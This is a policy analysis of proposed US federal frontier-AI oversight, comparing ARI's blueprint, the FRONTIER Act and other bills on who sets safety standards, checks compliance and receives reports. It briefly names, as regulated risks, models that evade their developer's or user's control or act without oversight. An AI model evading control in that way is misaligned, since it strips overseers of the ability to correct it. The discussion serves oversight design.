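# Dividing federal AI oversight between government examiners, accredited verifiers and developers

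## The three functions, the three parties and the law as it stands

As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal statute on the safety of its most advanced AI models, though members of Congress have proposed several. The proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with a very large amount of computing power. Most drafters set the threshold at about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which only the largest training runs reach.

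The drafters largely agree that the biggest developers should write down how they test for severe dangers, publish the document and report serious incidents. They disagree about who should do which job. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would keep the federal government at the center and let private inspectors help it later, if good ones appear. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give private inspectors much more of the work from the start. Another design would give a large part of the work to an industry-funded standards body, somewhat as U.S. stockbrokers fund the organization that polices them.

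### One promise and what hangs on it

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model. The developer has published a safety framework, a document that describes how it tests for severe risks, which results would lead it to act, and what it would then do. In the framework, it promised to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold back the release if the help was substantial.

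Somebody has to decide whether the promise is good enough, including what kind of test counts, how much help is too much, and what the company owes the public after a bad result. The proposals use the term "standards" for the binding minimum that these decisions set. Somebody other than the company then has to check that the framework meets that minimum and that the company ran the test and acted on it, which is called assurance. The result also has to reach a regulator, the public or both, and duties of this kind are called transparency.

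Each job could fall to a government examiner, an accredited verifier or the developer. A government examiner is a federal employee who tests models or inspects a company's safety practices. An accredited verifier is a private organization that the government has approved to do similar work. The bills call it an "independent verification organization", or IVO, and call its approval a license. Without outside rules, the developer in the example does nearly everything itself. It writes the promise, runs the test, reads the result and chooses what to publish.

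### Following a framework and having a good one

Assurance covers two checks. Compliance assurance means checking whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and adequacy assurance means judging whether that framework is good enough. Much of the argument over private verifiers depends on this distinction.

In the biological weapons test, a company's framework might call for fifty multiple-choice questions on virology and allow release if the model gets fewer than 45 right. The company runs the test, the model gets 41 right, and the company releases it. An examiner who looks only at compliance will find nothing wrong. One who looks at adequacy ought to object, because a quiz on facts shows little about whether the model can talk a novice through laboratory work. A second company might have an adequate framework but fail to follow it, for example by promising six weeks of probing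 by trained virologists and stopping after one as a competitor's launch approaches.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for federal law, builds on this distinction. ARI treats compliance as a technical finding against a fixed, published text, so the government may delegate that work. Adequacy, in ARI's view, is a policy judgment that shapes the next round of rules, and the government should never delegate it, however good private inspectors become.

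The FRONTIER Act would separate the same two checks and give both to private parties. Every large developer would hire an independent third party once a year to audit compliance. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed private verifier to assess continuously whether the framework and the practices around it are adequate, which is the judgment ARI most wants to keep in public hands. An earlier version of the plan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, had a single verifier do both in one "audit and assessment". A federal official would still write minimum requirements for frameworks and license the verifiers.

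I̶n practice the line is probably less clean than ARI makes it sound.

If a framework includes a promise of "thorough" expert testing, whoever checks compliance has to decide what "thorough" means, and is then judging adequacy as well as compliance. ARI's drafting rules would address part of this problem by requiring each framework to state its thresholds in terms of model behavior or test results and to explain why its testing methods suffice. The more exact the text, the more of the checking an outside firm could do without making policy.

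### Who does what under ARI's blueprint

In September 2026, ARI joined Common Cause, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in a letter urging Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set mandatory safety standards (ARI, 2026). The blueprint, published on August 6, applies that view to each function. It is a policy outline of about fifteen pages without statutory text, so everything in the table below is a proposal.

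| | Standards | Assurance | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Sets the binding minimum on a fixed cycle, penalizes breaches, and can issue emergency orders that courts review promptly | Does the main examining; accredits and supervises verifiers; in the last phase, assigns one verifier for each risk domain | Receives confidential filings, publishes a yearly report of combined findings, and can send in verifiers when something looks wrong |
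| Covered developers | Publish safety frameworks that meet the minimum, and keep them current | Open themselves to government examination; later, choose one verifier and accept another that the government assigns | Report every quarter, and soon after any major change, on how far AI has automated their own AI research |
| Accredited verifiers | Supply information and assessments for the next round of standards | Check compliance with frameworks, under government supervision | Carry out the examinations that the government directs |

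A few of these terms need unpacking. A covered developer is a company that meets the size tests for the federal duties. A risk domain is a category of severe harm that every framework must address, and ARI lists five:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

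An emergency order is a government order to halt or restrict a model because of imminent severe harm. The examinations in the top right-hand cell are for-cause examinations, which are unscheduled and follow an incident, a whistleblower's report, a worrying filing or two conflicting sets of findings.

When such a law took effect, the bottom row would be empty because no verifiers would be working yet. ARI itself judges that no healthy market of verifiers exists today and that one may never emerge. Government examiners would do all the assurance work at first. Verifiers would come in one risk domain at a time, after a federal official had certified that enough capable ones existed. If that certification never came, the rest of the plan would still work. Even in a mature market, verifiers would not write rules or impose penalties.

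The transparency column covers only the use of AI to do AI research, because ARI fears that progress there could move faster than any fixed schedule for reviewing standards. ARI would also require developers to publish their evaluation results, including the result of the biological weapons test, when they release a model to the public, but it places that duty under standards.

### What binds developers now

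The binding rules on safety frameworks are state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. California's law has applied since January 1, 2026, and New York's, as amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois lawmakers passed a third bill, SB 315, in 2026. It was still awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* appeared in June, but by August ARI counted three states with enacted framework statutes, which is consistent with Illinois being the third. Michigan and Massachusetts had similar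 bills at earlier stages.

All three statutes require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. As the Future of Privacy Forum sets out, California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, and the other two states allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

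The widest gap is in outside checking. Illinois requires independent audits. Legislators in California and New York considered a similar requirement but dropped it before the final text, CSIS found, so developers there need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Of the three functions, state law provides a fair amount of transparency and, in Illinois, some assurance. It does not guarantee adequate standards, which is ARI's main complaint. The company with the fifty-question quiz could publish its framework and follow it exactly, and no official would be responsible for judging whether the quiz was too weak.

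Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up voluntary testing, in which participating companies give the federal government access to their models before release. The executive branch has also intervened directly in release decisions. CSIS reports that on June 12 the government used an export control directive to block non-U.S. citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. ARI goes further, saying that the administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. ARI argues for a statute partly because written rules would replace this kind of improvisation.

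### The proposals in order

The federal texts overlap, and several of the same people stand behind them.

- June 4, 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, release the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) dates the release and names its most disputed feature in the headline.
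- July 23: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a product of the June framework. Its number is H.R. 9925, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) records.
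- August 6: ARI publishes its blueprint.
- November 19: Trahan releases a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.
- November 19: Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer publish an outline of the SAFE AI Act.
- January 2027: a new Congress convenes, and party control changes.

The June draft covered topics ranging from AI literacy in schools to notice of layoffs. By July the sponsors had narrowed the bill to frontier models, and ARI's reaction was mixed. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would displace state safeguards and that it gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

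The SAFE AI Act comes closer to ARI on the first of those points. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) outlines mandatory frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and a targeted emergency power. States could add stronger protections. Maloy, a Utah Republican, described the plan as bringing in "an outside set of eyes". Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the legislative text.

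As of early December 2026, no committee vote on H.R. 9925 is known. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trahan released the November revision as her own. With her party gaining ground, that version is probably a better guide to next year's bill than the July text, though the July text remains the fullest available.

### Which companies the duties would reach

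A company takes on every duty in ARI's blueprint if it meets two conditions. It must have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model with at least 10²⁶ operations, and it must have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year.

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. Any company that has trained or begun to train a model above 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large" one if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. The "very large" tier begins above $5 billion in revenue, with at least $10 billion in such spending. The duties pile up, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains, so each tier carries those of the tiers below it:

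- Every frontier developer reports critical safety incidents, and publishes a report on each new model it releases.
- Large developers also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo the yearly compliance audit.
- Very large developers also retain a licensed verifier to assess adequacy.

The two plans measure spending differently. ARI counts only training, over one year, while the bill also counts development, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, over three years. The bill's middle tier starts at $1 billion over that period, an average of about $333 million a year, which is well above ARI's threshold even without the revenue test.

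Two hypothetical companies illustrate the effect of this. Alder sells AI services. In the past 36 months it took in $9 billion, $4 billion of it in the last calendar year, and spent $15 billion on AI development. Birch is a research laboratory funded by investors. It spent $12 billion over the same period but took in only $20 million, and only its own staff use its model. Both companies have trained models using well over 10²⁶ operations and spent more than $1 billion on training last year.

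| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act | ARI blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Large developer, with all the frontier duties | Very large developer, with all the duties | Covered, with all the duties |
| Birch | Outside the law | Lowest tier only | Covered, with all the duties |

Most of the bill does not apply to Birch because the upper tiers require revenue as well as spending. Birch does not even have to file the report on new models, since that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to third parties. It must still report critical safety incidents and could be subject to an emergency order. Under the June draft, which set its tiers by revenue alone ($50 million a year to be covered at all, $500 million to count as large), Birch would have had no duties. State law has a similar gap, since the statutes also use a revenue test to decide which developers are large. ARI,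 by contrast, treats a developer's own use of a model, known as internal deployment, the same as public release, on the ground that dangerous capabilities can appear inside a company first.

Few laboratories will look like Birch, and a subsidiary of a rich company could not use the same gap, because the bill counts affiliates' revenue. ARI's test has an odd gap too. If Birch spent only $80 million on training the following year, it would no longer meet ARI's definition as written, even though it still ran the same model. It would remain a frontier developer under the bill.

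The thresholds will also become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a model trained below 10²⁶ operations may in time match today's frontier models. ARI would have the regulator review and adjust the compute figure on a fixed cycle, and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The same provision requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. Those requirements are compatible as long as only the largest training runs produce dangerous models. If a company built a dangerous model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the Under Secretary could not bring it under the law unless Congress amended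 the statute.

A one-way rule is useful because it stops an agency from extending its reach to ever smaller firms. In remarks carried by Ripon Advance, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor of the bill, praised it for focusing on a "handful of companies". ARI also wants to regulate a handful, but it would let the regulator add companies to the list as well as remove them.

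## Setting the standards: who decides what is safe enough

The handful of developers that a federal law would cover now decide for themselves how much testing is enough and how much danger is too much, and they can change their standards. ARI would have a federal regulator set the standards and revise them on a fixed cycle. The FRONTIER Act would put a general standard in the statute and let licensed verifiers decide much of what it means.

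### Standards that developers set for themselves

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before any competitor had one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a given level of capability, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon, the company would need stricter safeguards, and it would pause development and deployment if they were not ready in time. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.0 and dropped the commitment to pause.

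In explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were out by the time such studies finished. The company also cited slow government action and safeguards that no single company could build. RAND, a policy research institute, had judged the strictest level of protection against model theft "currently not possible".

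Williams and Freund treat competition as the main justification. If Anthropic stopped to build safeguards while its rivals carried on, it would fall behind, and less careful companies might take the lead. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use, and its promise to pause had never been as firm as many readers thought. The first version of the policy had a narrow exception for an extreme emergency. The next version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund first criticized the revision but came to accept it, partly because they prefer an honest account of constraints to a promise the company would not keep. The blogger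 thezvi is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the company has basically given up hard barriers to release and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable.

Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to make the change. In the same revision, the company removed radiological and nuclear risks from its list. It also dropped an AI research threshold set at fully automating an entry-level researcher's job, and kept only a higher one, set at a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0.

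A standard that a developer sets for itself can also lack substance from the start. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in cursory and general terms. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* charges more broadly that within two years all three leading developers had retreated from their safety commitments or found ways around them, and that no outside rule prevented it.

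Anthropic's point about competition supports a common rule. If every company has to stop at the same threshold, stopping there puts a company at much less of a disadvantage. Williams and Freund draw the same conclusion and think Anthropic should press harder for regulation. The company has drafted its own federal bill, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the leaked text much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. A common rule would do less about the ambiguity, because a federal regulator using the same tests would be as unsure as Anthropic was.

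### ARI's standards cycle

Under ARI's blueprint, the work of setting standards would go round in a loop:

1. Each covered developer writes a safety framework, names an officer responsible for it, and files it with the regulator, which publishes it in a catalog.
2. The regulator gathers evidence of four kinds: the developers' published commitments and research, independent safety research, the combined findings of examinations, and technical analysis from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.
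3. Using its own judgment, the regulator sets the binding minimum.
4. Developers bring their frameworks up to the minimum, and examiners check the frameworks and the companies' conduct.
5. At the next cycle the regulator starts again. If one developer has shown that a stronger measure works, the regulator can require it of everyone.

ARI does not specify how long a cycle lasts. It also does not specify what binds developers before the regulator first updates the minimum standards, "after the initial framework filing cycle." If only their own frameworks bind them until then, the company with the fifty-question virology quiz could lawfully keep using it in the meantime. A statute would have to set requirements for that period, probably a rough initial minimum.

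Developers would have plenty of influence over the standards, and ARI wants them to, because they have the deepest technical expertise. But they would not write the standards, because, as ARI argued in its earlier paper, those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. For much the same reason, the regulator would not simply average what companies do or copy the best of them. Under an averaging rule, a company could pull the minimum down by doing less. The regulator would consider what companies have shown to be feasible when setting the minimum, but could demand more than any of them has yet achieved.

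Accredited verifiers would also contribute evidence, but ARI would not let them write or interpret the standards. A verifier that could interpret a standard could attract clients by reading it leniently, because in the later phases of ARI's plan each developer would choose one of its verifiers. ARI also would not give verifiers their own governing body, because it does not want them to become a self-regulating guild.

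Having the government write the standard does not guarantee that it will be independent of developers, especially in the first cycle. By then, examiners would have few findings to contribute, and there would be little outside research. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, writes in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. The regulator would therefore rely heavily on documents that developers had chosen to write. This is a good reason to treat the first minimum as provisional, although ARI's rule, discussed below, would forbid lowering it.

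### The risk domains and what a framework must contain

For each of ARI's five risk domains, a framework would have to include thresholds, a defense of its testing methods, and the point at which the developer notifies federal authorities. For the virology quiz, the company would have to argue publicly that fifty multiple-choice questions are enough to judge whether a model can help make a weapon, and that claim would be hard to defend.

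The framework would also have to set out when the developer would stop. If people disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, ARI would have the developer halt further development or deployment until they settled the question.

The FRONTIER Act defines "catastrophic risk" rather than listing domains, and all its provisions on frameworks and verifiers depend on that definition. In the text before the U.S. House, the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also arise in one of a few ways, which overlap only partly with ARI's domains.

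| ARI's risk domain | Whether the FRONTIER Act's definition covers it |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats | Yes, if the model gives help with a weapon that is not publicly available; the bill does not name explosives |
| Offensive cyber capability | Yes, for help with a cyber weapon, or an attack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight |
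| Automated AI research | Not named |
| Harmful manipulation, including influence operations by foreign states | Not named |
| Autonomy, including misalignment and loss of control | Yes, if the model evades its developer's or user's control, or commits acts such as theft or assault without meaningful oversight |

ARI's standards would cover a foreign influence campaign that swung an election without hurting anyone, but the bill would not. The same is true of a hundred separate cyberattacks that each did $50 million of damage, because the bill counts harm per incident. The bill's narrower definition is easier to apply, since deaths and dollars are easier to count than manipulation. It also avoids giving a regulator power over "harmful manipulation", which could lead the regulator to drift toward judging political speech. ARI's mention of large-scale operations and foreign states reduces that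 danger but does not remove it.

Under ARI's plan, Congress would write all five domains into the statute, so the regulator could add domains but could not remove one on its own. A covered developer could not remove radiological and nuclear risks, as Anthropic quietly did.

### A safety margin that may never fall

ARI accepts that progress in safety science may allow looser technical requirements, but it insists that the public's safety margins must never fall below those of the previous cycle.

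Suppose the first cycle sets two minimum requirements. Trained testers who try to extract dangerous biological instructions from a model may succeed in no more than 1 of every 200 attempts, and the developer must have a person review each conversation that its filters flag. Two years later, one developer has built a much better filter and shows that testers now succeed only once in 1,000 attempts. In the second cycle, the regulator makes 1 in 1,000 the minimum for everyone and drops the human review, which no longer adds much. The rule seems to have worked as ARI intended, because there is one fewer technical requirement and the filters fail a fifth as often.

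But the models have improved in the meantime. Suppose an attacker who extracted instructions from the older model had a 2 percent chance of making a weapon with them, and the newer model's clearer explanations raise that chance to 20 percent. Suppose also that attempts have risen from 1,000 a year to 10,000. The risk per attempt is the filter's failure rate multiplied by the attacker's chance of success. Multiplying that risk by the number of attempts a year gives the expected number of weapons a year.

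| Way of measuring the margin | First cycle | Second cycle | Failure rate needed to keep it level |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the filter fails | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Chance that one attempt ends in a weapon | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Expected weapons per year | 0.1 | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |

The public is five times safer by the first measure, but worse off by the others, by a factor of two per attempt and twenty per year. ARI does not define "margin", but its wording is about what the public is exposed to, which fits the yearly figure best. On that reading, the regulator in the example has broken the rule even though it tightened the standard.

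Measuring the stricter quantities would be difficult. To show with 95 percent confidence that a filter fails less than once in 200 attempts, testers need about 600 attempts without a failure. For 1 in 20,000, they need about 60,000. Software can make that many attempts, but trained biologists cannot, and the two may find different weaknesses. The attacker's chance of success is even harder to measure. Anthropic could not establish nearly the same quantity with a laboratory trial, and nobody has a reliable count of attackers.

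A regulator could settle for the filter's failure rate on a standard set of attacks, which is measurable, but the figure would track the real danger less closely with every generation of models. The regulator would also need a policy on mistaken estimates. Suppose new research shows that the older model gave attackers a 0.2 percent chance of success, when the regulator had assumed 2 percent. If the regulator may now relax the minimum, a new estimate could lower any minimum, and developers will have an incentive to supply one. If it may not, an error in the first cycle stays in force until Congress amends the law or the law expires, which under ARI's plan would happen after nine years without reauthorization.

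ARI has a simpler provision that avoids most of this trouble by barring developers from deploying a system that exhibits behavior an earlier standard prohibited. Examiners can check this by rerunning old tests on the new model. The provision protects only against dangers already identified and written down, but it would work for those, and a drafter who had to choose between the two rules should probably keep this one.

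A minimum standard that can only rise also affects what companies are willing to show regulators. A leading developer may gladly demonstrate a strong safeguard if the regulator will then make its rivals pay for it too. A company unsure whether it can keep a safeguard running has a reason not to mention it, because it could become a permanent obligation.

### The FRONTIER Act's weighing of benefits and risks

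The FRONTIER Act has two layers of standards. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and would then review them at least once a year. The bill lists topics the regulations would have to cover, including how the developer identifies its risk thresholds, tests models against them, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, involves third parties, and protects its models from theft.

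Nearly all of these topics concern procedure, and the developer would choose the thresholds. An ambitious Under Secretary might read "minimum requirements" as authority to set the lowest acceptable threshold. A cautious one might check only that each framework has a passage on every topic, in which case a document as thin as xAI's might pass. Bullock thought the rulemaking power in the June draft, which extended to the "minimum quality" of frameworks, was among the draft's most valuable features, because no state agency could match the Commerce Department's experience with complex rules. He also warned that the power's value depends on the department doing a decent job.

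The other layer is a test of substance that applies only to the very large developers. Their licensed verifiers must assess whether the developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), describes the test as the benchmark for the verifiers' assessments.

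In its simplest form, the test compares a model's expected benefit with its expected harm. Suppose a model will bring $40 billion in benefits a year, and the feared catastrophe is a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. The expected benefit and harm are equal when the yearly chance of the pandemic is 0.4 percent, or 1 in 250.

Two verifiers now assess the model. One relies on written tests and the record of past incidents, and estimates the chance at 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is then $1 billion a year, so the model passes easily. The other watches novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help and estimates the chance at 1 in 100. The expected loss is then $100 billion a year, so the model fails. Both verifiers have applied the statute faithfully, and their results differ because they chose different methods.

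Under the bill, that choice begins with the verifier. An organization that applies for a license proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary grants the license after finding every element of the plan adequate. The bill does not require the approved plans to be consistent with one another. The Under Secretary could approve both verifiers in the example, and the developer could then hire the first. A private organization chosen by its own client would then have decided most of what the standard Congress wrote means.

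The Under Secretary could prevent this. The bill calls for regulations on minimum requirements for assessments, which could prescribe common methods or a common way to estimate probabilities. Verifiers would gain power only to the extent that the Under Secretary left those regulations loose, but a new office with 180 days to write several sets of rules might well do so. The June draft left more of the decision to the government. As Hadfield described it in the Washington Examiner, CAISI would decide what counts as acceptable risk, working with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts.

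The test has some odd consequences even when everyone agrees on the numbers. If the model's benefits doubled to $80 billion, the tolerable chance of a pandemic would double to 1 in 125, even if the safeguards did not improve. And because a model passes once its benefits outweigh the risk, the developer would not then have to install a $10 million filter that would halve the remaining risk. Under ARI's standards, a threshold for biological risk would stay the same however useful the model became, but this could block a model with enormous benefits.

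### Outcome standards and the missing yardstick

Supporters of the bill see its generality as a strength. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that technical standards written into a statute would become misguided or even inapplicable as models change. He approves of letting outside experts "take ownership of technical decision-making", which ARI wants to prevent. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the verifier model, similarly argues that Congress should set one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and let competing verifiers improve their methods for meeting it. If a verifier's work proved inadequate, the government would revoke its license.

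Hadfield, who helped develop the idea at Fathom, adds that many of the necessary tests do not exist yet. Researchers can learn a great deal by probing a model but still can't tell when they have tested it enough to call it safe. She argues in the Washington Examiner that a market for verification would draw money and talent into inventing better tests. Anthropic's trouble with biology testing supports her claim that tests are lacking. A regulator that had adopted the quick tests of biological knowledge as its standard would now learn very little from them.

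King's objection to putting technical standards in a statute doesn't apply to ARI's plan, which would put only the domains and general duties there and leave the rest to regulations that change every cycle. Speed is still a fair concern. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act, now a discussion draft, would make models meet government-set safety standards, but that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. A verifier can change a test in a week. ARI would rely on emergency orders for dangers that arise between cycles.

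Regulators and verifiers both lack good tests, and licensing verifiers does not supply them. Competition among verifiers might produce better tests sooner. Until then, someone has to judge models on poor evidence, and the disagreement is about whether that should be a regulator accountable to the public or a verifier accountable to a client.

Competition also works best when customers and regulators can tell good work from bad, and catastrophes are too rare to help them much with that. Suppose a verifier's methods are so poor that the models it approves carry a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. There would still be about a 90 percent chance of no catastrophe in ten years. The FRONTIER Act allows revocation without a disaster if models that a verifier approved turn out not to meet the statutory test. But to establish that, the Under Secretary would need a way to measure risk other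 than the verifier's own, and a broad outcome does not provide one.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the lack of a "common measuring stick". It proposes that federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months and attach required safeguards to each level, much as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels for laboratories. AI is somewhat harder to classify than this comparison suggests. Plutonium behaves the same way every year, but officials could assign a new AI model to a level only by using the tests that Hadfield finds inadequate.

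Opinion in Congress has moved toward more specific rules, though not every bill reflects this. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsors the act, sought to add language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act goes further. In a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs defended it on the principle that "no industry gets to police itself". According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep to them. They describe Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the current bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

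The two approaches could be combined more easily than the argument suggests. Under King's own proposal, CAISI would supply shared testing methods to government and industry, while other officials handled licensing and enforcement. The Under Secretary could require every verifier to run those shared tests alongside its own. Verifiers could still compete to find better methods, and an official could see when one of them kept passing models that the others failed. Someone in government would still have to decide which results on the shared tests showed that a model was too dangerous.

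## Examination by government: testing models and inspecting developers

ARI would have federal employees check, from the first day, whether developers meet the regulator's minimum standard. Teams of evaluators would test the models, and a standing oversight team would inspect the companies, including their records, staff and decision-making. The federal government now has a small evaluation team but nothing like the oversight team.

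### What each team would catch

Suppose that Alder, the hypothetical company with $9 billion in revenue, promises in its safety framework to hold back any model that gives trained testers usable instructions for a biological weapon in more than 1 of every 200 attempts. Its staff test a new model, find a rate of 1 in 400, and release it.

Federal evaluators then make 600 attempts of their own and get instructions nine times. A model exactly at the limit would average about three successes in 600 attempts, and would reach nine or more by chance only about four times in a thousand. The model has almost certainly crossed the threshold. Alder had tested a version from before the last round of training, and that round made the model more willing to answer. An inspector who read only the company's paperwork would have missed the problem, because the paperwork showed a completed test, a passing score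 and the right signatures.

The evaluators find nothing wrong with Alder's next model. The inspectors ask for the logs behind the company's own test report, but there are none. The testers had fallen behind schedule, and someone copied the figures from the previous report. Alder released the model without knowing whether it was safe, which no test of the model could have revealed. The public was in no danger this time, but Alder could easily do the same again.

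ARI wants both teams because evaluations can reveal that a model crossed a threshold while its developer did nothing, and inspections can reveal that the developer never ran the evaluations. Evaluators also cannot check some of the promises in a framework just by questioning a model, such as those about who can overrule the safety officer, how well the company guards its model against theft, and what the staff do with it before release.

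### Why adequacy stays with the government

ARI would let accredited verifiers check whether a developer follows its framework, but not judge whether the framework is adequate. This is a little puzzling, because ARI defines adequacy assurance as checking whether a framework meets the federal minimum in force. That task is much like the one ARI would delegate, since both involve comparison with a published text.

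The difference arises because a federal minimum has to be general. Suppose it requires a testing method "sufficient to detect substantial help to a novice". The first examiner to decide whether a fifty-question virology quiz is sufficient has in practice settled what the rule means, and other developers will adjust their tests to match. That examiner is effectively interpreting a standard, which ARI would not let verifiers do. The argument weakens as standards become more exact, but exact standards are a long way off for risks that nobody yet knows how to measure well.

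ARI's rule also has a drawback: it reserves for the government the work that demands the most expertise, since judging a test is harder than confirming that a company ran it. If the government cannot hire people who can judge tests, public control will not ensure good decisions. The FRONTIER Act would let licensed verifiers judge adequacy, at least for the very large developers, so the government would need fewer such experts. It would still need some to determine which verifiers deserved a license.

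### What sets off an unscheduled examination

Most examinations under ARI's plan would follow a schedule, but an incident, a whistleblower, a worrying filing or conflicting findings could prompt a for-cause examination at any time. Conflicting findings would be rare at first because the initial phase has no second examiner. They would arise only if the two federal teams disagreed with each other or with the developer.

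Whistleblowers matter most for faults that evaluators cannot see. An Alder employee who knew about the copied figures could bring inspectors in within days, even if the next scheduled visit were months away. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, that employee would have no official channel for reporting the problem, a gap that ARI criticizes.

Examiners would have their own duty to report immediately if they saw an imminent risk of severe harm that neither the standards nor the developer's framework covered. The finding could support an emergency order.

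### The Federal Reserve as a model

ARI would pattern its oversight team on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. The Fed assigns each of those banks a dedicated team of examiners who follow it all year. They read its internal risk reports, meet its managers and directors, and examine particular activities in depth. They also examine the same activity at several banks at once, which makes it easier to see which ones are lagging. When they find a weakness, they issue a formal finding that the bank has to address, and they mark serious ones for immediate attention. If the bank doesn't fix the problem, the Fed can lower its rating and then take enforcement action, which ranges from a private agreement to a public order.

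Much of this would carry over to AI. Examiners who knew a developer well would notice when its safety team shrank or its tests got shorter, and they could compare how several developers test for the same risk. An evaluator who sees each model for a few weeks before release would miss most of that.

Examiners can also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, collapsed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day. The Fed's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*, published the following month, reports that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers.

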